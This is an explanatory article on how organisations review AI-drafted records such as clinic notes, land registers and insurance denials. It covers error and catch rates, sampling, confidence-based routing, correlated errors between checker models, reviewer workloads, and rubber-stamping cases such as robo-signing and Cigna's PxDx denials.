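# Human Review of Machine-Generated Records Over Time

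## Machine-generated records and what human review is for

Human review of machine-generated records means having a person check what software has written before an organisation stores it and acts on it. A machine-generated record is a note, decision, transcript, log entry or other document that software produces and somebody keeps for later use. Software now takes seconds to draft documents that professionals used to write, leaving the professionals to read, correct and approve them. This change is under way in medicine. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

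### The life of one record

When a patient comes to a clinic short of breath, the doctor may ask permission to start an ambient scribe on a phone. This software records the conversation and drafts the visit note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, divides the process into stages. The microphone and the phone turn sound into numbers. Speech recognition turns the numbers into a transcript, picking the most likely words where the audio is unclear, and further processing tries to identify who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a note by predicting one likely piece of text after another.

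Each stage works from the output of the stage before it and has no access to the visit. If the doctor sees a swollen ankle but does not mention it, that observation never enters the process, and a question the doctor asked may be recorded as something the patient reported. The note will probably read smoothly despite such omissions and errors.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how one such product, Abridge, works in a large US academic health network. On internal benchmarks, its speech recognition has a word error rate of 12.7%, roughly one word in eight, though it recovers 97% of medical terms. The draft draws on the patient's earlier notes and diagnoses as well as the current visit. The doctor sees the draft next to the transcript, can highlight any phrase to see the passage it is based on, then edits and signs the note. NHS England's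 *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires clinicians to check the draft every time they use a scribe, soon enough and with enough time for a meaningful review, and to correct any inaccuracy before the note enters the record.

Healthcare organisations often keep the source material only briefly. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, and UCSF Health, in San Francisco, tells patients that it deletes recordings within 30 days. NHS England lets an organisation delete both recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. GAO warns that some products may not store them at all. There are good privacy reasons for this, but *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) points out that immediate deletion rules out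 any later check on whether the transcript was accurate.

The note itself stays in use after the visit. A medical coder uses it to code the insurance claim, another doctor reads it before the next appointment, a referral letter summarises it, and registries and other AI tools take data from it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the kind of case to worry about. The draft may leave out the patient's breathlessness, so that the next clinician does not know it ever came up, or it may contain a wrong dose that is repeated in the next medication list. None of these later readers was in the room, and after a month or so none of them can listen to the recording. They have only the signed note, and they will take the signature to mean that somebody compared the note with the visit.

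Other records follow much the same process, with different sources and reviewers. Software writes care records from home visits, drafts police reports from recorded audio, and composes replies to patients' messages. It also extracts data from stacks of documents into a table, and it proposes that an insurer deny a claim, based on a file that a human examiner could also open. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write changes to software code that a programmer should read before they go into use. The programmer can also check the changes by running the code, which isn't possible with a clinic note.

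### Three purposes of review

Listing "human review" as a safeguard shows only that somebody was involved. Hopkins, who has a background in British policing and investigations, makes this complaint in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, and would want to know what the reviewer was checking, what they were checking it against, and what happened after the approval. An earlier question is what the review is for.

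The doctor who signs a clinic note reviews it to correct that note. A disease registry that has used software to extract 10,000 entries from old charts must instead decide whether to load them, knowing that nobody will read them all. Manufacturers faced this problem long ago. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, describes how the US military tested bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, some might have failed in battle. Inspectors therefore used acceptance sampling, testing a random sample from each lot and accepting or rejecting the whole lot based on the result.

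A hospital needs measurement to know how well its scribe works and how well its doctors check the scribe's notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial example from the University of California, Davis. Over two months, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes, and for 356 of the drafts they also filled in a short survey on what was wrong and how much harm it could do. The survey was separate from correcting the notes and was meant to show the health system what kinds of error the tool made and how often.

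A review that does one of these jobs well can be useless for another. Doctors may correct many notes before signing them, but this produces no count of the errors they missed, and their edits are a poor substitute for one. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and some of that difference must come from personal taste in writing. Of the 960 notes with data, 143 were not edited. Some of those were presumably good drafts, but others may have gone unread, and an edit log doesn't show which.

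Acceptance sampling has the opposite weakness. NIST stresses that the purpose of sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality. A registry that accepts 10,000 entries after finding no errors in a sample of 200 has corrected nothing in the 9,800 that nobody read. Measurement does not correct the whole collection either, and the Davis survey covered fewer than one note in twenty.

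*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI-drafted legal documents, raises the more radical objection that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and a judgment about one does not carry over to the next. This is right for a lawyer filing one brief, who must correct a citation to a nonexistent case even if 95% of other briefs were sound. But the objection does not apply to a firm that wants to measure how many of its 10,000 drafts on file are faulty, since it can estimate the number by checking a random sample.

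The purposes of review can also conflict. Misrai and colleagues insist that audit for learning, peer review, discipline and the supply of legal evidence are different activities under different rules, and they want audit strictly separated from any disciplinary process. They fear that clinicians may otherwise start talking for the recording instead of for the patient. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* assigns correction to users, who approve each output, and measurement to the organisation, which audits its clinical documentation and collects its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer.

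### Error rate, catch rate and what remains

The *error rate* is the share of records that contain an error before anyone reviews them. The *catch rate* is the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds. *False flags* are the reviewer's mistakes in the other direction, sound material marked as wrong. The *residual error rate* is the share of records that still contain an error after review, and it is the figure that matters to the coder, the next doctor and everyone else who relies on the record later. When reviewers correct every error they find,

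residual error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose software produces 10,000 records and 5% of them, or 500, contain an error. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% finds and corrects 300, and the other 200 go into storage uncorrected. The residual error rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02, or 2%.

The 5% is plausible. Taylor and colleagues report that 5.3% of the rated drafts in the Davis pilot contained an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The 60% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. At a catch rate of 30%, 350 of the 500 faulty records would survive. Reviewing messages is a different task from reviewing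 clinic notes, so the figure does not transfer directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a qualified reader finds most errors.

The simple formula leaves things out, starting with how to decide what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes, including physical examinations written up for telephone calls. When they varied the standard of proof on a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, so an error rate means little unless the standard is reported with it.

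A faulty record may also contain more than one error. By one grouping, the 177 faulty notes in that study held about 265 distinct errors, or about 1.5 per note. If all 500 faulty records in the example held two errors, and the reviewer had an independent 60% chance of finding each, only 36% of the records would be free of errors after review, leaving 320 faulty records instead of 200.

Review also depends on the reviewer correcting the errors they find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-benefit payments, treats finding and correcting errors as separate steps. Software flags a case, and in the baseline the person who handles a real error corrects it 80% of the time. At that rate, the 300 errors found in the example would yield 240 corrections and leave 260 faulty records. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court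 that he had found the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court still received the uncorrected draft, so the review he described had no effect on the filing.

False flags do not appear in the formula, but they take up reviewers' time. The food-benefit simulation assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, so 300 correct flags come with 75 false ones. A reviewer who "corrects" an accurate record because of a false flag adds an error.

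Organisations usually know how many corrections their reviewers made. That number depends on the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so neither rate can be calculated from it alone. The table applies the basic formula to 10,000 records under four invented pairs of rates.

| Error rate | Faulty before review | Catch rate | Corrected | Still faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 60% | 300 | 200 |
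| 5% | 500 | 30% | 150 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| 2.5% | 250 | 20% | 50 | 200 |

A manager who sees 300 corrections could have a store with 200 faulty records or one with 700. A fall from 300 corrections to 150 could mean the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading closely. To tell these cases apart, the organisation needs an independent way to find out what the reviewers missed.

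### Why better software makes checking harder

Improving the software reduces the number of faulty records, up to a point, but it also makes the reviewer's job worse. If 5% of records contain errors and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer reads about 33 records for each error found. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the reviewer reads more than 300, even if their attention never slips.

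Reviewers' vigilance tends to slip. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They are also prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, concludes that highly accurate output can cost more to verify than less accurate output. It cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate, and adds that even a well-motivated supervisor can review only a limited amount.

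In the table, halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5% still leaves 200 faulty records if the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. A fall that steep is an assumption, and a large enough improvement in the software would outweigh any loss of attention. At an error rate of 1%, at most 100 faulty records could remain, even without review. But the review would then contribute very little, while everyone who later relies on the records would still trust the signature.

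This is already starting to happen with clinic notes. Before a doctor sees a draft, Abridge runs a second model to remove statements that the conversation does not support. In internal tests, that model detects 97% of them. The doctor then has to look for the errors it missed in a mostly accurate note. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians left roughly 80 to 90% of the generated text unchanged, and that they accepted a larger share as they gained experience. The economists interpret this as doctors learning to work with the tool, but the results would look the same if doctors had gradually stopped checking.

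## Measuring the errors and choosing which records people check

Before an organisation decides which records its staff should read, it needs to know what errors the records contain, how often they occur, and how much harm they could do. A vendor's figures are based on other users and settings, and on the vendor's own definition of an error. A short pilot on the organisation's own records gives a better estimate, though still a rough one.

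### A pilot that counts errors by kind and severity

The Davis pilot shows that such a count can take little effort. Taylor and colleagues asked the pilot's 31 physicians, all volunteers and most in family or internal medicine, to rate 20 drafts each over two days. The form had four questions about each draft: whether it misreported or misattributed something from the visit (an accidental inclusion), whether it left out something the physician would have written down (an omission), whether it contained something nobody had discussed (a hallucination), and whether it might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group (bias).

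Physicians rated 356 drafts and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. An electrocardiogram reported as an echocardiogram scored 2, a wrong dose in the treatment plan scored 4, and a mistaken instruction to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, scored 5.

| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Share of drafts | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
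| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

The 23 high scores belong to 19 drafts, the 5.3% mentioned earlier, because some drafts had more than one serious error. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained an error that could do serious harm. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time spent reading the draft.

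Physicians who rate drafts from their own visits know things that even a perfect transcript would not show an outside auditor, such as that an ankle was swollen when nobody said so. But they can report only the errors they notice. A physician who trusts the scribe too much when signing notes will probably trust it too much when rating them, so the 5.3% leaves out whatever the raters missed. The raters were also early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. Nobody else scored the same drafts, so a 3 from one physician may mean the same as a 4 from another.

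The ratings also apply to the drafts, not to the signed notes that the next doctor reads. The number of serious errors left in the signed notes is unknown. Physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the drafts that had edit data, so they may not have removed every serious error.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with recorded transcripts. An organisation can do this for a random sample of notes from its pilot if it starts before the recordings are deleted. Fox and colleagues, who work at the AI-evaluation company Composo, used AI models to make that comparison for three other products and found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. This is close to the 18% at Davis, but the products and the standard were different, so the match may be partly luck. More usefully, they found that failures cluster in allergies and medication, invented patient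 identities, and the telephone examinations mentioned earlier. In one consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

### Weighing the errors

In a raw count of errors, a missing remark about hobbies counts as much as a missing allergy. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tried to correct for this using seven scribes and eight acted consultations. Four doctors scored every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the average of their scores became the error's weight, *w*. A linear impact score adds up the weights. An exponential one adds up *eʷ − e*, so an error of weight 2 counts for 4.67 and one of weight 5 for 146. A fatal error is then as bad as two and a half negligible errors (weight 2) on the linear scale and 31 on the exponential scale.

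Neither scale is inherently correct. Choosing one means deciding how many small errors to accept to avoid a large one, and an organisation should decide this before it sees which product scores best.

Weighting errors by severity changes which kind looks worst. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors in the study by Draper and colleagues, but only 5.3% of them scored 4 or more for severity, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. In the Davis figures, too, hallucinations were rated serious more often (9 of 41) than omissions (7 of 64). Reviewers still need to look for omissions, which were so common in the Draper study that they accounted for 60% of the severe errors.

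Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, graded notes against a prepared list of the facts each should contain. Across 14 simulated visits, five digital scribes got 26.3% of these facts wrong or left them out, and the average note had three errors that could do moderate to severe harm. For a pregnant patient whose baby was moving less, two of the five scribes omitted an aspirin allergy. Grading against a list takes longer than using the Davis form, but it does not depend on a physician noticing what is missing.

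### Comparing drafts with human notes

A 5% error rate is easier to interpret when we know how well people do the same task. In April 2026, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a comparison by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. They recorded five primary care visits with actors as patients. According to Federal Practitioner, eleven scribes and three clinicians wrote a note from each recording, and six raters scored the notes without knowing which came from scribes and which from clinicians. The raters used a 50-point scale covering ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness.

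The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives scores of 42.2 against 34.8 for chest pain and 38.4 against 32.8 for heart failure. The gap was far wider for back pain, at 43.8 against 20.3. Melillo (2026), reporting from the meeting where Reddy presented the results, wrote that the back pain recording had heavy background noise and that the patient and doctor wore masks. A pilot run only in quiet offices could miss the largest gaps in quality, so pilots should include the noisiest rooms where staff will use the scribe.

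The comparison used blinded raters and a human baseline, both of which Davis lacked. But the clinicians wrote from recordings, with no patients waiting, and may have written better notes than they usually do. Contracts with the vendors also prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual products. Anderson, who was not involved, pointed out that nobody tested the notes that go into the chart, which clinicians have edited.

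Other comparisons have had different results. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, across 18 pairs from real appointments. The sample is small, but busy clinicians do write sparse notes, and the scribe's lead was largest for organisation and thoroughness, two of its weakest areas in the Veterans study.

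None of these scores is an error rate. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies in *For the record* and found that note-quality scores did not consistently track clinical safety. A well-organised note with one wrong dose can score higher than a clumsy but correct one. Quality scores can help a buyer choose between products, but the choice of which records to check should depend on errors and their severity.

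### Full review, exceptions, samples or none

With an error rate in hand, an organisation can estimate what a check is worth. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $3 per record, 5% of records contain an error, and the reviewer catches 60% of them. Each error caught then costs

$3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60) = $100.

Full review pays for itself if the average uncorrected error does more than $100 of damage. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the threshold rises to $1,000. A wrong dose easily does more damage than that, but a misspelt street name in a delivery log never will.

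The sum does not account for who bears the damage. An organisation that counts only its own losses will check too little. For example, an insurer pays to check whether its software has wrongly proposed to deny a claim, but the patient bears the damage if the error is missed.

When a check should happen depends on how soon the record will be used. If an evening carer uses a home-care record to see which tablets to give, somebody has to read it before it goes out, because a check next week is useless. Registry entries that researchers will analyse next year can wait for a sample check, because any fault found can still be fixed in the whole batch. Some errors are easy to correct at first and very expensive to correct later. One wrong digit in a land register attaches a plot to the wrong record, which a clerk can fix in a minute before the land is sold, but not afterwards.

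People who can see a record about themselves and object to it provide a further check. A claimant who receives a refusal with reasons may well appeal, but someone misquoted in a police report may not find out until much later. Complaints also cover only some errors. Patients charged too much will complain more often than those charged too little, and a patient reading the visit note is more likely to notice a false diagnosis of diabetes than a missing sentence about breathlessness. The right to object therefore justifies lighter checking only for errors that the person can recognise and has a reason to report.

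Full review before use makes most sense for records that can quickly do serious harm, such as prescriptions and treatment plans. Random sampling suits large collections where single errors are minor and correctable. Leaving records unreviewed is defensible for those such as rough transcripts that staff use only to search a recording, as long as the recording still exists and anyone who relies on a passage listens to that part of it.

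Review by exception falls between these, with people reading only the records that meet some condition. The condition can be based on the stakes. An insurer might have an examiner read every proposed denial and only a sample of the approvals. The condition can also be based on the likelihood of error, and simple rules can catch some errors without an AI model. For example, a rule could flag any note that records a physical examination during a telephone consultation, which is almost certainly wrong.

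Sometimes an organisation cannot choose which records people check. NHS England requires clinicians to check every draft, so a British clinic can use exceptions to decide which notes get a second reader, but not to excuse anyone from the first reading.

### Routing by confidence

Rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated, so many systems use the model's own uncertainty to decide which records need a careful look. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the government of Bangladesh uses to digitise handwritten land registers. The model drafts each record from a scanned page. A member of staff checks the draft against the scan, and a second person approves it.

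The model assigns a probability to each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) as it writes. The system scores each field by its lowest token probability, because one misread digit makes a plot number wrong. If every field scores at least 0.99 and the page passes every validation rule, the reviewer does a quick check, either confirming the values with one key or opening the full editor. Reviewers check all other pages field by field.

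On index pages from 15 villages absent from the model's training data, the confidence rule sent 2,702 pages (52.8%) to the quick check. All but 19 of these (99.3%) were completely correct. The rule sent 97.2% of the faulty pages to full review. The way the developers measured the model's confidence mattered a good deal, because the probability of a field's first token, which is easier to use, separated right from wrong index fields little better than chance.

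On index pages, routing added little to the time saved by having a machine-generated draft. Four operators handled these pages 3.3 times faster than by typing when they gave the draft a quick check, and 2.9 times faster when they gave it a full review. The difference was larger on full land records, at 4.7 times faster with a quick check and 1.9 times with a full review.

Setting the threshold requires records whose correct values are already known. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes the procedure for invoices and order forms. The operator chooses a maximum error rate for accepted fields, such as 1%. A statistical test on the records with known values then finds a threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit, at a chosen level of confidence.

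The guarantee holds only while new records resemble the ones used to set it. In Bangladesh, a threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one set of villages gave 98.7% on another. Munim and colleagues found no rule that reached 99% in every village while passing a useful share of pages. They advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing its quick-checked pages. The same problem arises when a hospital adds a clinic with a different patient population or a vendor updates its model.

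Asking a language model how sure it is works less well. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), software worked out the sequence of treatments each patient had received, and people reviewed the least certain cases first. The actual error rate among the unreviewed cases fell below 5% once reviewers had covered 63% of patients. If they had used the model's stated confidence to decide when to stop, they would have continued to 84%. An estimate calibrated against the reviewers' findings closely tracked the actual error rate.

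Accuracy among the accepted records means little by itself, because a system can score very well by accepting only the easiest 1% of records. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy together with the share of documents sent to people, the rate of critical errors among those accepted automatically, and the reviewers' workload. A buyer can reasonably ask a vendor for all of these figures.

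Confidence scores suit land registers, where the typical error is a misread digit in a known field. They are much less useful for clinic notes because they cover only the words the model wrote, so a symptom it left out gets no score.

### Routing by a second model

A second model can check a draft against its source for missing facts, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Fox and colleagues, found that the models it tested detected omissions much less reliably than added or altered content. They took notes they had corrected against the transcript and made faulty copies, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering something in 202. Models then scored both versions. With ties counted as half, the eight designs tested gave the faulty copy the lower score 79 to 94% of the time for added or altered content and 50 to 63% of the time for omissions, where random guessing would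 give 50%.

The task is harder in real use, where there is only one version of each note. When Fox and colleagues told the models to look for missing information and give a verdict, the models flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions and polling the models several times did not help much.

The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

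Specialised tools may be better than general language models at identifying omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians examined the ten most likely omissions that a specialised program proposed for each of 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of the 250 proposals clinically meaningful, compared with 33.2% for a general language model. Both clinicians considered only 28.4% meaningful, so reviewers' standards vary here too. The test measured how often the proposals were right, but an organisation would also need to know how many omissions the program missed.

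A checker is most useful when it errs on different records from the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that judge the same statements. If the models accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the false statements, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

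of the false statements. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.5% of false statements. If the better model's errors all lie among the other's, both are wrong on 5%, ten times as many, and their agreement gives no extra protection. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, the figure is 2.1%. Disagreement then exposes 57% of the better model's errors, where independence would have exposed 90%.

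Buying the checker from another company reduces the correlation somewhat. In one set of tests on the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. An accurate checker from the same family can be a better choice than a mediocre one from another family.

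Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent models would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

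These were tests with fixed questions, and the correlation between a scribe and its checker could be higher or lower. One reason to expect it to be higher is that both usually work from the same transcript. If the speech recognition transcribes the doctor's "fifteen" as "fifty", the note will match the transcript and the checker will find nothing wrong. Different products can also fail on the same material. Anderson and colleagues found that all five of their scribes missed or garbled the same 4.3% of the key facts.

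### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

Suppose software produces 10,000 records and 5% of them contain an error. A checker flags 80% of the faulty records and 10% of the sound ones, and people read only what it flags.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so a person reads it | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| All records | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

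The reviewers' workload falls by 86.5%, and their task becomes more rewarding because about three in ten of the records they read are faulty, instead of one in twenty. But 100 faulty records now go unread.

Reviewers also miss errors in the flagged records. If they catch 60%, they correct 240 of the 400 and leave 160, which with the 100 unflagged errors makes 260 faulty records. Reading all 10,000 at the same catch rate would have left 200. To match that, reviewers of flagged records have to catch 75%. They might well manage it, because errors are more common in what they read and they could spend seven times as long on each record for the same total effort. If the organisation uses the whole saving to reduce staff time, it should expect more errors to remain than under full review.

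The 80% is an assumption, and it may hold for some kinds of error but not others. Suppose half of the 500 faulty records are faulty because something is missing, and the checker flags only 37% of those, as the better method did in the tests by Fox and colleagues. If it still flags 80% of the rest, it flags about 292 faulty records in all, and 208 go unread. The total number of flags drops from 1,350 to about 1,240, which a manager could easily attribute to a quiet month.

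Reviewing only the flagged records cannot reveal errors that the checker misses. The organisation also has to have people check a random sample of unflagged records against the source material. The sample must be large enough to find errors that may affect only one record in a hundred. Mixing these records with the flagged ones and hiding the flags helps keep reviewers from assuming that an unflagged record is correct.

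## Setting workloads and targets that leave time to check

Once an organisation has decided which records people should read, it has to give them enough time. It is safer to base targets on how long a proper check takes than to divide the day's records by the number of staff, as managers often do.

### Calculating capacity

The starting figure comes from timing competent reviewers while they compare records with the source material. Suppose the average is 4.5 minutes. A reviewer who has seven hours a day for checking, after breaks and meetings, can handle

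420 minutes ÷ 4.5 minutes ≈ 93 records.

A target of 200 leaves 2.1 minutes for each record, less than half of what the check takes.

Daily targets need to be based on the mean review time. If nine records take three minutes each and the tenth takes 18, the median is three minutes but the mean is 4.5. A manager who plans on the median will expect 140 records in a seven-hour day, when the reviewer can check only about 93. If one record in ten also needs a five-minute correction, the mean rises to five minutes and capacity falls to 84 records a day.

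Timings from system logs can mislead, because a team that already skims will log two minutes a record, which makes a target of 200 records a day look reasonable. A checking time is only useful alongside the share of errors reviewers catch at that speed.

### Backlogs

If 200 records arrive each day and one reviewer checks 93, the backlog grows by 107 records a day. After four working weeks it reaches 2,140 records, which would take the reviewer 23 working days to clear. A record that joins the queue then waits more than a month, so a health network that keeps audio for 30 days will have deleted the recording before the record is reviewed. Adding a second reviewer slows the growth to 14 records a day.

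Even enough staff for the average day is not quite enough, because records arrive unevenly and some take far longer than others. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying checking times, the average wait before a check begins is

wait = average checking time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the day that the reviewer is busy. At 4.5 minutes a record, the wait is 18 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and 86 minutes at 95%. As *u* approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit. Real offices don't match the model exactly, but they too need some slack if records must go out the same day, and slack is easy to mistake for waste.

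Software can add records to the review queue at almost any rate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists failures that organisations should plan for, including oversight that reaches its limit faster than people can intervene. When that happens, an organisation can hire reviewers, slow the software, release some records unchecked, or let the reviewers speed up. Reviewers tend to speed up by default because that is the only option that needs no decision.

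### What an output target rewards

Suppose 5% of records contain an error. Suppose also, using invented catch rates, that a reviewer who spends 4.5 minutes on each record catches 60% of the errors and a colleague who works to the target of 200 catches 20%.

| In one day | 4.5 minutes a record | 2.1 minutes a record |
|---|---|---|
| Records approved | 93 | 200 |
| Faulty records among them | 4.7 | 10 |
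| Caught and corrected | 2.8 | 2 |
| Approved with an error | 1.9 | 8 |

A manager who counts only approvals will think the second reviewer is twice as productive as the first, although the second corrects fewer errors and approves four times as many faulty records. But with a catch rate above 28%, the second reviewer would correct more errors in a day than the first, who never reaches 107 of the records. Nobody can tell whether faster reading helps without measuring what reviewers miss.

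The target also penalises reviewers for finding errors. A reviewer who spots a wrong dose falls behind while looking up the right one and correcting the note, whereas one who misses it goes straight on to the next record. This can affect how well reviewers check even if none of them decides to be careless.

Patent examiners provide some of the best evidence that time limits change what reviewers approve. At the US patent office, examiners get an average of about 19 hours per application, but the allowance shrinks with each promotion, and senior examiners get roughly half as much time as junior ones. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions, rejected fewer applications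 as obvious and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

Promoted examiners are also more experienced and less supervised. Experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops at each promotion, which helps to separate their effects. Looser supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Patent examination is also much slower work than checking a clinic note, so the study supports the direction of the effect of having less time, but not its size.

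In the US foreclosure scandal of 2010, mortgage company employees signed court documents with almost no checking. Courts in many states allowed a lender to repossess a home based on an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt. A GMAC Mortgage employee testified to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without verifying the affidavits. That workload left less than a minute for each document. Other large mortgage companies had similar "robo-signers", and in 2012 the five largest agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses.

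The fact that people signed records without reading them does not show how many of the records were wrong. Federal regulators who examined about 2,800 foreclosure files found that the borrowers were generally far behind on their payments, though some foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The error rate may have been fairly low, but the courts could not have known that from the affidavits.

### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

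The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare each medical bill with a list of tests and treatments it accepts for a given diagnosis. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that when a bill did not match the list, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. Citing internal documents, they reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

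At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 4.5 minutes each, they would take 22,500 hours, or about 77 doctors working full-time for the two months. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 cases in ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one doctor handled 121,000 in January and February 2022.

The speed mattered financially. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims was cheaper than reviewing them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

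The company also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reports that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, without naming a source. Even if that figure is right, it can't be used as the error rate for all denials, because patients with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Cigna disputes much of this. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company described PxDx as a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025)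 also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

That lawsuit began in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims en masse "without meaningful medical review". On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they used the software. Drozd found that this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contradicted the plan's plain language.

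At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, so Drozd did not rule on whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review anything. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits, with permission to amend them, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three plaintiffs after Cigna submitted evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through PxDx.

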